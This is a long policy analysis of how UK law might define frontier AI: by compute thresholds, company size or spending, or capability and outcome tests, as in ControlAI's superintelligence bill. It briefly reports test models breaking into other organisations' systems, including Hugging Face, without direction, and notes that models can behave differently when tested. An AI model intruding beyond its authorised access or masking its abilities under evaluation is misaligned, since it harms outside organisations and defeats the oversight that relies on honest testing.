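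Wrongly including a model does little harm if the developer only has to send AISI a form, but a great deal if the developer has to stop work. Parliament would therefore have to decide on the duties before it could choose a sensible threshold.

Sanders and Casar did not mention a compute figure in the summary they published before introducing the bill. They would use compute only to decide which systems to pause. Their permanent ban on superintelligence does not depend on a compute figure, because they define superintelligence by what a system can do.

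### The same ability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently, for example with better data or better designs. A model can then match an older one with much less compute. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the compute needed for a given ability is:

**compute needed = original compute ÷ (yearly improvement)^years**

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years, the computation needed to train a model with that ability would fall by a factor of 27 if training efficiency improved threefold each year, or 216 if it improved sixfold.

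| Time since the ability first appeared | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, a developer could reproduce the ability within three years while staying below even the EU's lower threshold. At the slower rate, this would take a little over four years.

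The slower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. This was an average over about a decade, with a wide margin of error, and it measured performance by how well models predict text. The compute needed for a model to be able to plan a cyber attack could fall faster or more slowly.

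The law still covers the leading companies as training becomes more efficient, because they generally use the savings to build better models and continue to train with as much compute as they can afford. Followers fall outside it because they can match last year's best model at a fraction of the cost.

How much this matters depends on what Parliament wants to prevent. A new kind of danger will probably appear first in one of the largest models, which a fixed threshold will still cover. But if Parliament wants to limit how many people have a model that can help make a biological weapon, more of those models will fall below a fixed threshold each year.

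### Computing after the main training run

The formula above covers the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Developers then improve the model in further stages. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely.

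Lawmakers have to decide whether to count this work. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the first stage. Suppose the developer then has it write 6 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains it on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so this adds 8 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model above the EU's higher threshold only if both stages count.

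The AI Act and SB 53 both count the compute used in later stages of training as well as the first. This closes a loophole but makes the total harder to estimate in advance. A developer may keep improving a model for months after release, so a model could start below the threshold and cross it when customers are already using it. When a company retrains someone else's model, the EU generally makes it responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

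Neither law's threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A user can often get better results by letting the same model work for longer, try several approaches and check its own answers.

Counting this compute would not solve the problem. The general model in the worked example uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write each token. A long task of 10 million tokens would take 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than it took to train the fraud model but only about one part in 4.5 million of the general model's training compute. Even a thousand such tasks would barely change the general model's total or affect which side of the threshold it was on, though the extra compute might make a large difference to whether it could break into a network.

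### Updating the number

The usual reply to these problems is to change the threshold as technology changes, and the laws and bills take different approaches:

- **EU:** The Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technological developments make this necessary.
- **California:** A state department has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.
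- **Sanders–Casar bill:** The head of the new AI department would adjust the figure every year.
- **S. 2938:** The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

An outdated threshold is likely to last longer if more people must agree to change it. But whoever can change the threshold can also decide whom the law covers. A minister who could lower it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ without a vote in Parliament could bring in hundreds of models that MPs never meant to regulate. Peers have already objected to the wide powers ministers want in the Regulating for Growth Bill, and they would probably ask for a vote on each change to the threshold too.

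When voting to change the compute threshold, Parliament would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. As training becomes more efficient, Parliament would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability. But leading developers also use more compute over time, and more companies reach any fixed threshold, so Parliament would have to raise it to keep the law to a handful of companies.

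Under the UK's definition, a model stops being frontier AI once rivals overtake it, however dangerous it remains, which suggests raising the threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep such a model covered by the law, but would also bring in many newer models from smaller companies. No single threshold can both track a fixed level of danger and cover only a fixed number of companies.

Ministers would have to tell Parliament which of the two they wanted. The campaigners' concern about biological weapons suggests the first, while Labour's promise about a "handful of companies" suggests the second.

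### Compute as a first filter

Parliament could also use compute only to decide which models a regulator should examine. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would notify AISI or another body and provide evidence about the model. The regulator would then decide whether heavier duties should apply, based on what the model could do.

The EU's higher threshold already works partly as a filter, because developers can challenge it and the Commission can include models below it. Wang and colleagues object that a regulator cannot tell from compute which uses of a model are dangerous. Compute can still work as a filter despite this limitation, as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

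That condition becomes harder to meet as training gets cheaper. If a filter catches a model that doesn't need regulating, the mistake is easy to correct. The developer of a huge weather model that crosses the threshold can explain that it only forecasts the weather, and the regulator can exempt it. But a small developer with an unexpectedly dangerous model has no reason to contact anyone, and the regulator may not know that the model exists. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, but the panel has to find out about it first.

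A low threshold would miss fewer models but create more work. AISI had tested just over 30 models by January 2026, and it could not examine 200 or more in the same depth. To reduce the work, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations could first report each model's size, its intended uses and the results of their own tests. AISI could then spend most of its time on the largest models and any others whose reports looked worrying. It would have to rely on companies to report honestly, so Parliament would need to set penalties for false reports.

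Schuett and colleagues also recommend a gradual approach, though for safety duties. They want governments to start with broad principles and close supervision, build up regulators' expertise, and then add more specific rules. In the UK, an Act could state the purpose of the threshold and leave the number to regulations, which Parliament can change more quickly than an Act. The first number might well be wrong, and the regulator would have better evidence by the time the number was revised.

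### Regulating the company

Another approach is to put duties on companies that develop frontier AI, whatever the size of each model. This would suit incidents like those of 2026, when models that developers were testing got into other organisations' systems. A company could be required to keep test environments secure for all its models, including small experimental ones below any compute threshold.

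It would also give companies less reason to keep a model just below the threshold, and a company's duties would not change each time it added another stage of training or let a model work longer on a task.

SB 53 uses both computing power and company size. It applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

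Four invented developers show the effect:

| Developer | EU: presumed systemic risk | California: frontier developer | California: fullest duties | Revenue test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with the fraud model, revenue $20 billion | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI company with a model at 3.6 × 10²⁵, revenue $5 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI company with a model at 2 × 10²⁶, revenue $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
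| Start-up with a model at 2 × 10²⁶, revenue $20 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A revenue threshold cannot work alone, because it would cover any large bank or supermarket that uses a fraud detector. California avoids this by applying its revenue test only to developers of frontier models. But the test then gives the start-up lighter duties than the established company in the row above, even though their models are equally large.

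Such a start-up is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. A company like this could train a very large model while earning almost no revenue. It could also pay compliance staff with investors' money, so its revenue alone would not show whether it could afford them.

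### Spending instead of revenue

Spending on research or computing is a better guide than revenue to what a company is building. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to SB 53, including by adopting its revenue test.

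Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take the 20,000 chips in the hardware example about 145 days, or 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million. So a threshold of $100 million in spending and one of 10²⁶ operations would have covered companies of roughly the same size.

Spending tests would also become outdated in the same way. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer could match the $139 million model for about $5 million after three years, and for less if chips became cheaper. A spending test would still identify the companies trying to build the best model, because they would keep spending, but it would miss those that only wanted to catch up.

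A test based on all AI research spending would cover more of a company's work, including failed experiments and later stages of training. But spending would be harder to check than compute. A technology group might count the same engineers as AI researchers for one purpose and as cloud computing staff for another. A law would also need to include spending by affiliates and partners, or a group could divide its research among several companies to keep each one below the limit.

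Britain already has a law that uses company size as a filter. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can impose special duties on a technology company only if its turnover is more than £25 billion globally or £1 billion in the UK. The authority must also investigate and find that the company has lasting market power in a digital activity. Google and Apple have both been through this process.

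An AI law could copy the procedure but would need a different measure of size. Companies with market power usually have a large turnover, but a company that has sold very little can still build a dangerous model. UK turnover would be an especially poor test for a developer that lets anyone download its model for free, because thousands of people in Britain could be running the model while the developer had no British revenue.

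## Can the law define the boundary by what a system can do?

A compute threshold covers a huge weather model but misses a small model that can plan a cyber attack. Parliament could instead define regulated systems by what they can do. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced in the Commons on 8 September 2026, takes this approach. Its text shows that such a definition is hard to write and would be hard for a developer to follow.

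### Three kinds of definition

A law can define a system by its generality, meaning how many distinct tasks it can do well. This is the most direct way to exempt narrow tools such as fraud detectors, which do only one thing. But someone has to decide what counts as a distinct task. A model that translates between 40 languages does one task, or 1,560 if each combination of source and target language counts separately. Generality is also a poor guide to danger, since even a small, cheap model such as GPT-5 mini is general-purpose.

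The law could list specific dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for these, at least roughly, but "serious" is hard to define. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook gives an attacker some help, so the law needs a comparison, perhaps with what the same person could achieve using a search engine. This kind of definition doesn't depend on how broad a system's abilities are, so a specialised hacking program could meet it as easily as a frontier model. It also covers only the dangers that lawmakers have thought of.

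A definition by outcome describes the damage a system could do without specifying the method. It covers ways of causing that damage that nobody has foreseen, but it is the hardest of the three to test because it would be unsafe to let a system attempt the damage.

Lawmakers often combine these approaches. California Compute (2025) records that legislators working on SB 53 merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into one of "catastrophic risk". The final law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving one of a few listed behaviours, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Sanders–Casar bill, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or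 disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is mainly about general ability and the second is about outcome.

### What Sobel's bill would prohibit

ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published a full draft before Sobel introduced the bill. The definition of superintelligence in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from September, is almost identical to the draft's, although other clauses may have changed.

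ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their jobs. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

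This definition is based on outcomes and does not require the system to be cleverer than people or able to do many tasks. Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, but the definition does not require any of those abilities either. The law might therefore count a narrow system that could disable the army's communications as "superintelligence", but it would exclude a highly intelligent general system that had no way of threatening the state.

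The draft's verbs vary widely in strength. Rendering the armed forces ineffective would be a catastrophe, but burglars routinely circumvent the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security rules out trivial cases, but leaves a wide range between those and catastrophe. The draft also joins the four authorities with "and", so it is unclear whether a system must be able to overcome all four or just one.

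Since nobody knows exactly when a system will meet this definition, the draft also covers three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources:** measurable inputs to development. Ministers would have to include compute and could add others. Suppliers that ministers designate would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and, as far as they know, why.
- **Skills:** abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four, which are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
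- **Accelerants:** research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely. Ministers would have to list the automation of AI research, where AI systems shape the work and no person has approved each main stage in advance.

So the draft defines what it bans by outcome and uses capability to identify what might lead to that outcome. Compute has only a supporting role, and the draft sets no number of operations above which a model is in scope.

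### The offences

ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or to help someone else do so. Helping would include work designed to bring about a "material improvement" in one of the precursor skills. It would also include work on a listed accelerant, which would be a separate offence too. Deploying or operating a superintelligent system would also be illegal.

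A developer could commit the main offence through recklessness. Prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the developer's work could lead to superintelligence, and that the developer ignored or accepted that risk when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. If the work had materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume that the risk was substantial.

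An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Someone charged with intentional development could not argue that the work was meant to do good, or that it followed a voluntary safety code.

These offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. Google DeepMind's London researchers could be affected, but a model trained and run entirely in California would be legal.

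To address this gap, ControlAI would require the home secretary to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors, with inspections to check that countries comply. The government would hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year. Parliament cannot make other countries sign, so a duty to seek a treaty is about as much as a British statute can impose.

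### How it would apply to three systems

A bank's fraud detector and a scan reader would probably both count as "AI systems" under the draft, which uses the term for any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs in ways its developers did not fully specify. But neither could seriously damage national security by overcoming the police or the army, and neither has a precursor skill.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face plainly have one, because they gained unauthorised access to another company's systems without anyone directing them to. Lawyers could argue over whether they are already superintelligent in the bill's sense. A prosecutor could say that a model can subvert the government in its work if it can get into a department's network and disrupt it. The defence would reply that the department can disconnect its computers and carry on, and that "serious damage" to the country's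 security means something far worse. The defence is probably right today, but its case would weaken as models improved.

| Test in ControlAI's draft | Fraud detector | Scan reader | Frontier model with strong hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Is it superintelligence? | No | No | Probably not yet |
| Does it have a precursor skill? | No | No | Yes, breaking into computer systems |
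| Could its developer have to take precautions? | Yes, but light ones | Yes, but light ones | Yes |
| Could improving it be a crime? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes, if its hacking gets materially better |

The last row matters most to frontier developers. The draft bill would restrict work that companies do now, although it is presented as a ban on a hypothetical technology. A British security firm that trained a model to find flaws before criminals did would be improving the same ability that criminals want, and the bill makes no exception for defensive work. It also binds the Crown, so government cyber defenders would face the same restriction if they trained such a model.

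The draft also contains no exemption for specialised AI. Miotti told the Epoch Times, in remarks that California Insider published, that countries could ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications". He is right about "many", but the draft protects those applications only indirectly. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for people who develop AI systems, and the burden would have to be proportionate to the risk that the developers' work improves a precursor skill. That risk is close to zero for a system that reads scans, so its developer might only have to confirm that the rules did not affect it.

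A narrow tool such as a very successful automated trading program might qualify, even though it can only trade. Such a program can control financial assets with little human involvement, and one of the four listed skills is obtaining or directing enough money to buy infrastructure or hire people.

Even the fraud detector raises a small doubt, because banks can use software that tries out many model designs and keeps the best one. ControlAI's description of automated AI research could cover that software, since it includes designing, training and optimising AI systems with limited human approval. A court would probably not apply it to a bank, because an accelerant has to make superintelligence significantly more likely. But the penalty for the offence could be life imprisonment, so the bank's lawyers would want the law to state the exclusion explicitly. A sentence excluding systems that can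 perform only a narrow set of tasks would largely remove the doubt, though it would bring back the problem of counting tasks.

### What happened to the bill

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, parliamentarians including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, urged Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

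Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP introduce a bill after a short speech in favour of it. The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was listed for Friday 13 November. MPs often run out of time for Ten Minute Rule bills on Fridays because other private members' bills come first.

It is unclear whether MPs debated this question, but they probably did not. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, intended to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", a term that would also need defining before it could go into a statute.

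The bill is very unlikely to become law without government support. Ministers have not published a detailed criticism of its wording, but they have doubts about the concept. In a written answer in December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, though he thought people must take the possibility seriously.

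The draft also needs the line-by-line checking that bills get in committee. For example, its penalty for failing to take precautions refers to a subsection about ministers' reviews rather than the one that creates the offence. MPs could easily correct that, but only if the bill got parliamentary time.

### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel's earlier amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill defines superintelligence differently. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the term covers AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

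This is narrower because the system has to act autonomously and be able to do all three things. A cyber weapon that stayed under its operators' control would not qualify, although it might under Sobel's later bill. But "upend international stability" has no obvious legal meaning, and a court would struggle to decide whether a model was capable of it.

The vagueness would do less harm in the amendment, because the shutdown power does not depend on that definition alone. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, a minister could order a data centre or AI system to shut down if it posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. That risk could come from a hostile state using an ordinary AI model. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular exercises. They would get as much notice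 of an order as possible and could challenge it in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and start monitoring for further incidents before reopening.

A criminal offence needs a more precise definition than an emergency power. A data centre that receives an order knows what it has to do, even if the minister relied on a vague test to issue it. But a developer has to work out for itself what the test means, months before any prosecution. A definition by outcome therefore suits the amendment better than the ban.

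In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed it in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. But he thought Britain's dependence on foreign technology was the larger weakness. Civo would gain if customers moved to British suppliers.

The government opposed the power on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and reports the government's argument that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The argument is right about a model running in Texas, but it does not apply when attackers are using a British data centre and its owner refuses to disconnect them.

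Peers can still pass an amendment that the government opposes, but it is much less likely to become law, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) points out. On 19 October ministers tabled their own amendment, intended to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation with industry and more detailed regulations would follow.

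### Building a model to find out whether it is legal

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, but it cannot test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. If the law bans models with a certain ability, the developer may discover that it has built a banned model only when the test results arrive. By then, someone could steal the model. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

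This circularity is a problem for any law that relies on capability or outcome. In ControlAI's draft it particularly affects the presumption about risk, which applies when work has already "resulted in" a material improvement. A company might train a model to write better software and find that it has also become better at breaking into networks. Although the company did not intend this improvement, the court would start by presuming that the risk had been substantial.

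There are three main replies, and each solves part of the problem.

**Staged testing.** A developer can save copies of a model during training and test each one. Suppose the law bans models that complete more than 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer might decide to stop at 35 per cent. If successive copies scored 22, 27 and 32 per cent, the developer could see that the model was nearing the limit and slow down or change the training data. But if the next copy scored 43 per cent, the model would already be over the limit. More frequent tests make such a jump less likely but cost more. A finished model can also gain ability when someone gives it better tools, so a developer needs to leave some margin.

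**Forecasts from smaller models.** A developer can train a series of small models, measure how their scores rise with compute, and extend the trend. One simple method uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the odds triple with every tenfold increase in compute, then:

**predicted odds = odds for the smallest model × 3^(number of tenfold increases)**

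An invented series starts with a model that completes 2 per cent of the tasks:

| Training compute | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, measured | 0.020 | 2% |
| 10²³ FLOP, measured | 0.061 | 6% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, measured | 0.184 | 16% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, predicted | 0.551 | 36% |

The forecast puts the large model just under the 40 per cent limit, so the developer goes ahead. If the odds rise fivefold at the last step instead of threefold, the model will complete about 48 per cent of the tasks and be illegal. Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text more reliably than a particular skill, which may improve suddenly. Changes in training methods between the small models and the large one make the forecast even less reliable.

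**Compute as a trigger for tests.** If Parliament used compute only to decide which models had to be tested, the developer of a large model would know before training that it had to test, when to do so and who had to see the results. It could not know the results in advance, but it would break the law only if it skipped the test or carried on after failing it.

All three replies depend on accurate tests. Models can behave differently when tested, so passing does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

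The replies work best together, because a developer can get a warning from forecasts before it spends much money and then check those forecasts with tests during training. ControlAI's draft allows for some of this. Ministers could prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, and could issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level. But the evidence would not be conclusive, so a developer that stayed below every threshold could still face a court dispute over whether its model had improved too much.

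### Could a developer know that it was breaking the law?

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal offences to be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them liable. The law can still use general standards. Dangerous driving, for example, means driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Drivers can follow that rule because they broadly agree on what careful driving looks like. AI developers have no comparable agreement about how much a model's hacking ability may improve before the improvement is "material".

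ControlAI's draft would have someone with relevant expertise judge, on the evidence available at the time, whether an improvement was meaningful. Experts could easily disagree about a model that found 20 per cent more security flaws than its predecessor but needed more time.

The draft gives some developers more certainty than others. The developer of a scan reader could be almost sure that it was acting legally, and a company trying to build an AI system able to defeat the armed forces could be sure that it was breaking the law. Most frontier developers would be less sure, because they want models that are better at programming, persuasion and research, and each of those overlaps with a skill on the draft's list.

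The draft would give individuals, but not companies, a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would also have to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution did not stop developers from disclosing accidental results. The offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the scheme, so a developer that made a worrying discovery before the scheme existed might have nowhere safe to report it.

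Ministers face the same trade-off between precision and flexibility when they write rules for less powerful systems. In a Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint defended a broad power over AI-generated content. He said there was "no stable technological line" between categories of chatbot, according to de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the government's wording "limitless" but "uncertain in application". Hanson objected that her alternative would have created offences that did not require intent or knowledge. Peers voted for it anyway, by 203 to 148.

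A frontier law could give developers more certainty by making it a crime to breach a specific duty rather than to build a certain kind of system. A developer can know whether it has notified AISI, run the required tests at the required stages, stopped when a score passed the published limit and waited for permission to continue. A frontier regulator could also give advance rulings on training plans, which ControlAI's draft does not provide for. Companies can already ask HM Revenue and Customs in advance how it would tax some transactions. An AI company could submit its forecasts and test schedule before renting the chips, and rely on the ruling as long as it had told the truth and the results stayed within the range it had predicted.

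## Which systems do not fit either side of the boundary?

It would be easy to decide whether a frontier AI law covers a fraud detector with 14 inputs or OpenAI's newest model. Other systems already in use are harder to classify. A company can build a single-purpose product on a model with thousands of uses, and a model that works only with proteins may be more dangerous than most chatbots. Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a small one, or connect several modest models to make a capable agent.

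### A general-purpose model inside a narrow product

TORTUS, a British company, makes software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Great Ormond Street Hospital led a trial of it at NHS sites in London. Doctors use the software for one task, but a large language model writes the notes. In a study published in 2025, TORTUS staff and NHS clinicians had GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, write notes from consultation transcripts. Doctors checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found that about 1.5 per cent contained something the model had made up.

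Suppose a tool like this leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. Several parties could have prevented the mistake:

| Party | What it can do about the fault | Does it answer to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain the model | Rarely |
| Product company | Change the model's instructions, add checks or switch to another model | Possibly, in negligence or product liability |
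| Hospital | Require checks or stop using the tool | Usually |
| Doctor | Correct the note before approving it | Usually through the hospital |

The product company can improve its product a lot without changing the model. In the 2025 study, the researchers reduced serious errors by changing GPT-4's instructions and the order of the steps. But if the model tends to play down women's reports of pain, the product company can only work around the fault, because only the developer can retrain the model.

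The developer has little legal reason to hurry, because liability usually falls on the last organisation in the chain, as in the UK Government's recruitment example. Here that is the hospital. The product company, one step up the chain, is sometimes liable, but the model's developer is a step further removed.

American courts generally hold the supplier of a part liable only if the part was itself defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues consider this rule a poor fit for AI. It works when the part stays recognisable, as a brake does in a car. Once a model has been retrained, the original can't be separated from the changes in the same way, so a court has to examine each change and its connection with the harm, in a case most patients could not afford.

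The chain is shorter for a bank that builds its own fraud assistant, such as the GPT-5 mini system that Shuster and colleagues tested for investigating suspicious payments. If the model misread a map of purchases, the bank could rewrite the model's instructions or have an analyst check the result. The customer would complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman, but neither could make OpenAI correct the model.

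Regulators have a similar difficulty. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that very few regulators had the powers to examine AI's developers, rather than only the companies using it. He named the competition authority as one of the exceptions (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). According to the European Commission, developers of general-purpose models in the EU must at least tell companies that build on them what the model is for, how to integrate it and what kind of data it was trained on, but the UK has no equivalent duty.

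The note-taking tool may also have no product regulator, because it probably does not count as a medical device. If a frontier law exempted it as a narrow product on the assumption that existing rules covered it, that assumption could be wrong.

### Biological design models

ESM3, a model from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, takes what a scientist knows about a protein's sequence, shape or function and predicts the rest. Its developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein. Models like this could speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but some of the same capabilities might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

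Evidence on how much biological AI models would help an attacker is limited. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's documented abilities with seven steps between deciding on a biological attack and carrying it out. The researchers judged from documents, without testing the model, that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that their list simplifies some of the largest obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection. Other researchers, whom they cite, concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to the real-world danger.

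Developers have done some testing of their own. The Arc Institute, which released a DNA model called Evo 2 in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the model's training data. The institute then tested the model and found that it performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. But anyone can download Evo 2, so the institute cannot control how other people retrain it.

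A model's abilities are only part of the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes ranking biological AI by the combination of what someone could misuse it for, who can get access to it, and how serious the consequences would be. The ranking is a rough guide for policymakers, and nobody has validated it as a scoring system, but it shows why two versions of one model might need different treatment.

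ESM3 is a good example. EvolutionaryScale lets people download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but offers the larger ones only through its own service, with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. For the smallest, the standard formula gives:

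**6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ parameters × 7.71 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP**

This is about 1/1,500 of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and 1/15 of the threshold that helps identify general-purpose models. A compute threshold is therefore least likely to cover the version with the fewest controls on access. Even the largest version is well below the systemic-risk threshold, as is Evo 2, at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

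Lowering the threshold would not be enough to bring ESM3 under the EU's rules. The AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to general-purpose models, which the European Commission identifies mainly by their ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues point out that protein sequences are not language in this sense. Yet the Act's criteria for designating risky models mention biological sequences, so its drafters seem to have had models like ESM3 in mind. Such a model could fit the Act's description of a risky model and still fall outside its rules because it is not general enough.

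In February 2024, the UK Government avoided this problem by making highly capable narrow AI a separate category. It expected these models to reach superhuman performance within a field such as biology, and warned that someone could misuse a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. It left open the possibility of separate measures and promised to keep gathering evidence.

That was sensible, because protein design has no obvious regulator. The MHRA would assess any resulting medicine, and the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, but neither approves the design software. Lord Tarassenko gave AlphaFold as his example of narrow AI that sector regulators could look after, but Qureshi and colleagues list it among the models that may fall into the same gap as ESM3.

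### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A company can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. The original developer often does the computing and hosts the fine-tuned model for a fee, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). This lets the developer withdraw access if something goes wrong, which it cannot do once it has released the model for anyone to download.

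Distillation transfers skill from one model to another. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar answers. The developer does not need access to the teacher's parameters, so a company can distil a rival's model just by using it, although the rival's terms of use may forbid this.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to produce about 800,000 training examples. It then trained several smaller models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The retrained Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent on a set of American competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 per cent for R1. Both models were below the EU's higher threshold for training compute. The standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main training of R1's base model, and a similar figure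 for the original Qwen model.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

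When the number of parameters stays the same, the test depends only on the number of training tokens. Alibaba trained the original Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to use more than 6 trillion to become the provider. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 10,000 tokens and it trained on them three times, it used 24 billion tokens, or 1/250 of that threshold. DeepSeek would therefore not normally become the provider of the improved model, even though the improvement was large.

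The result would be different if Alibaba had done the same work, because the Commission applies the one-third test only to other companies. Orrick notes that later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model, however little compute it uses, so Alibaba would remain responsible for the improved version.

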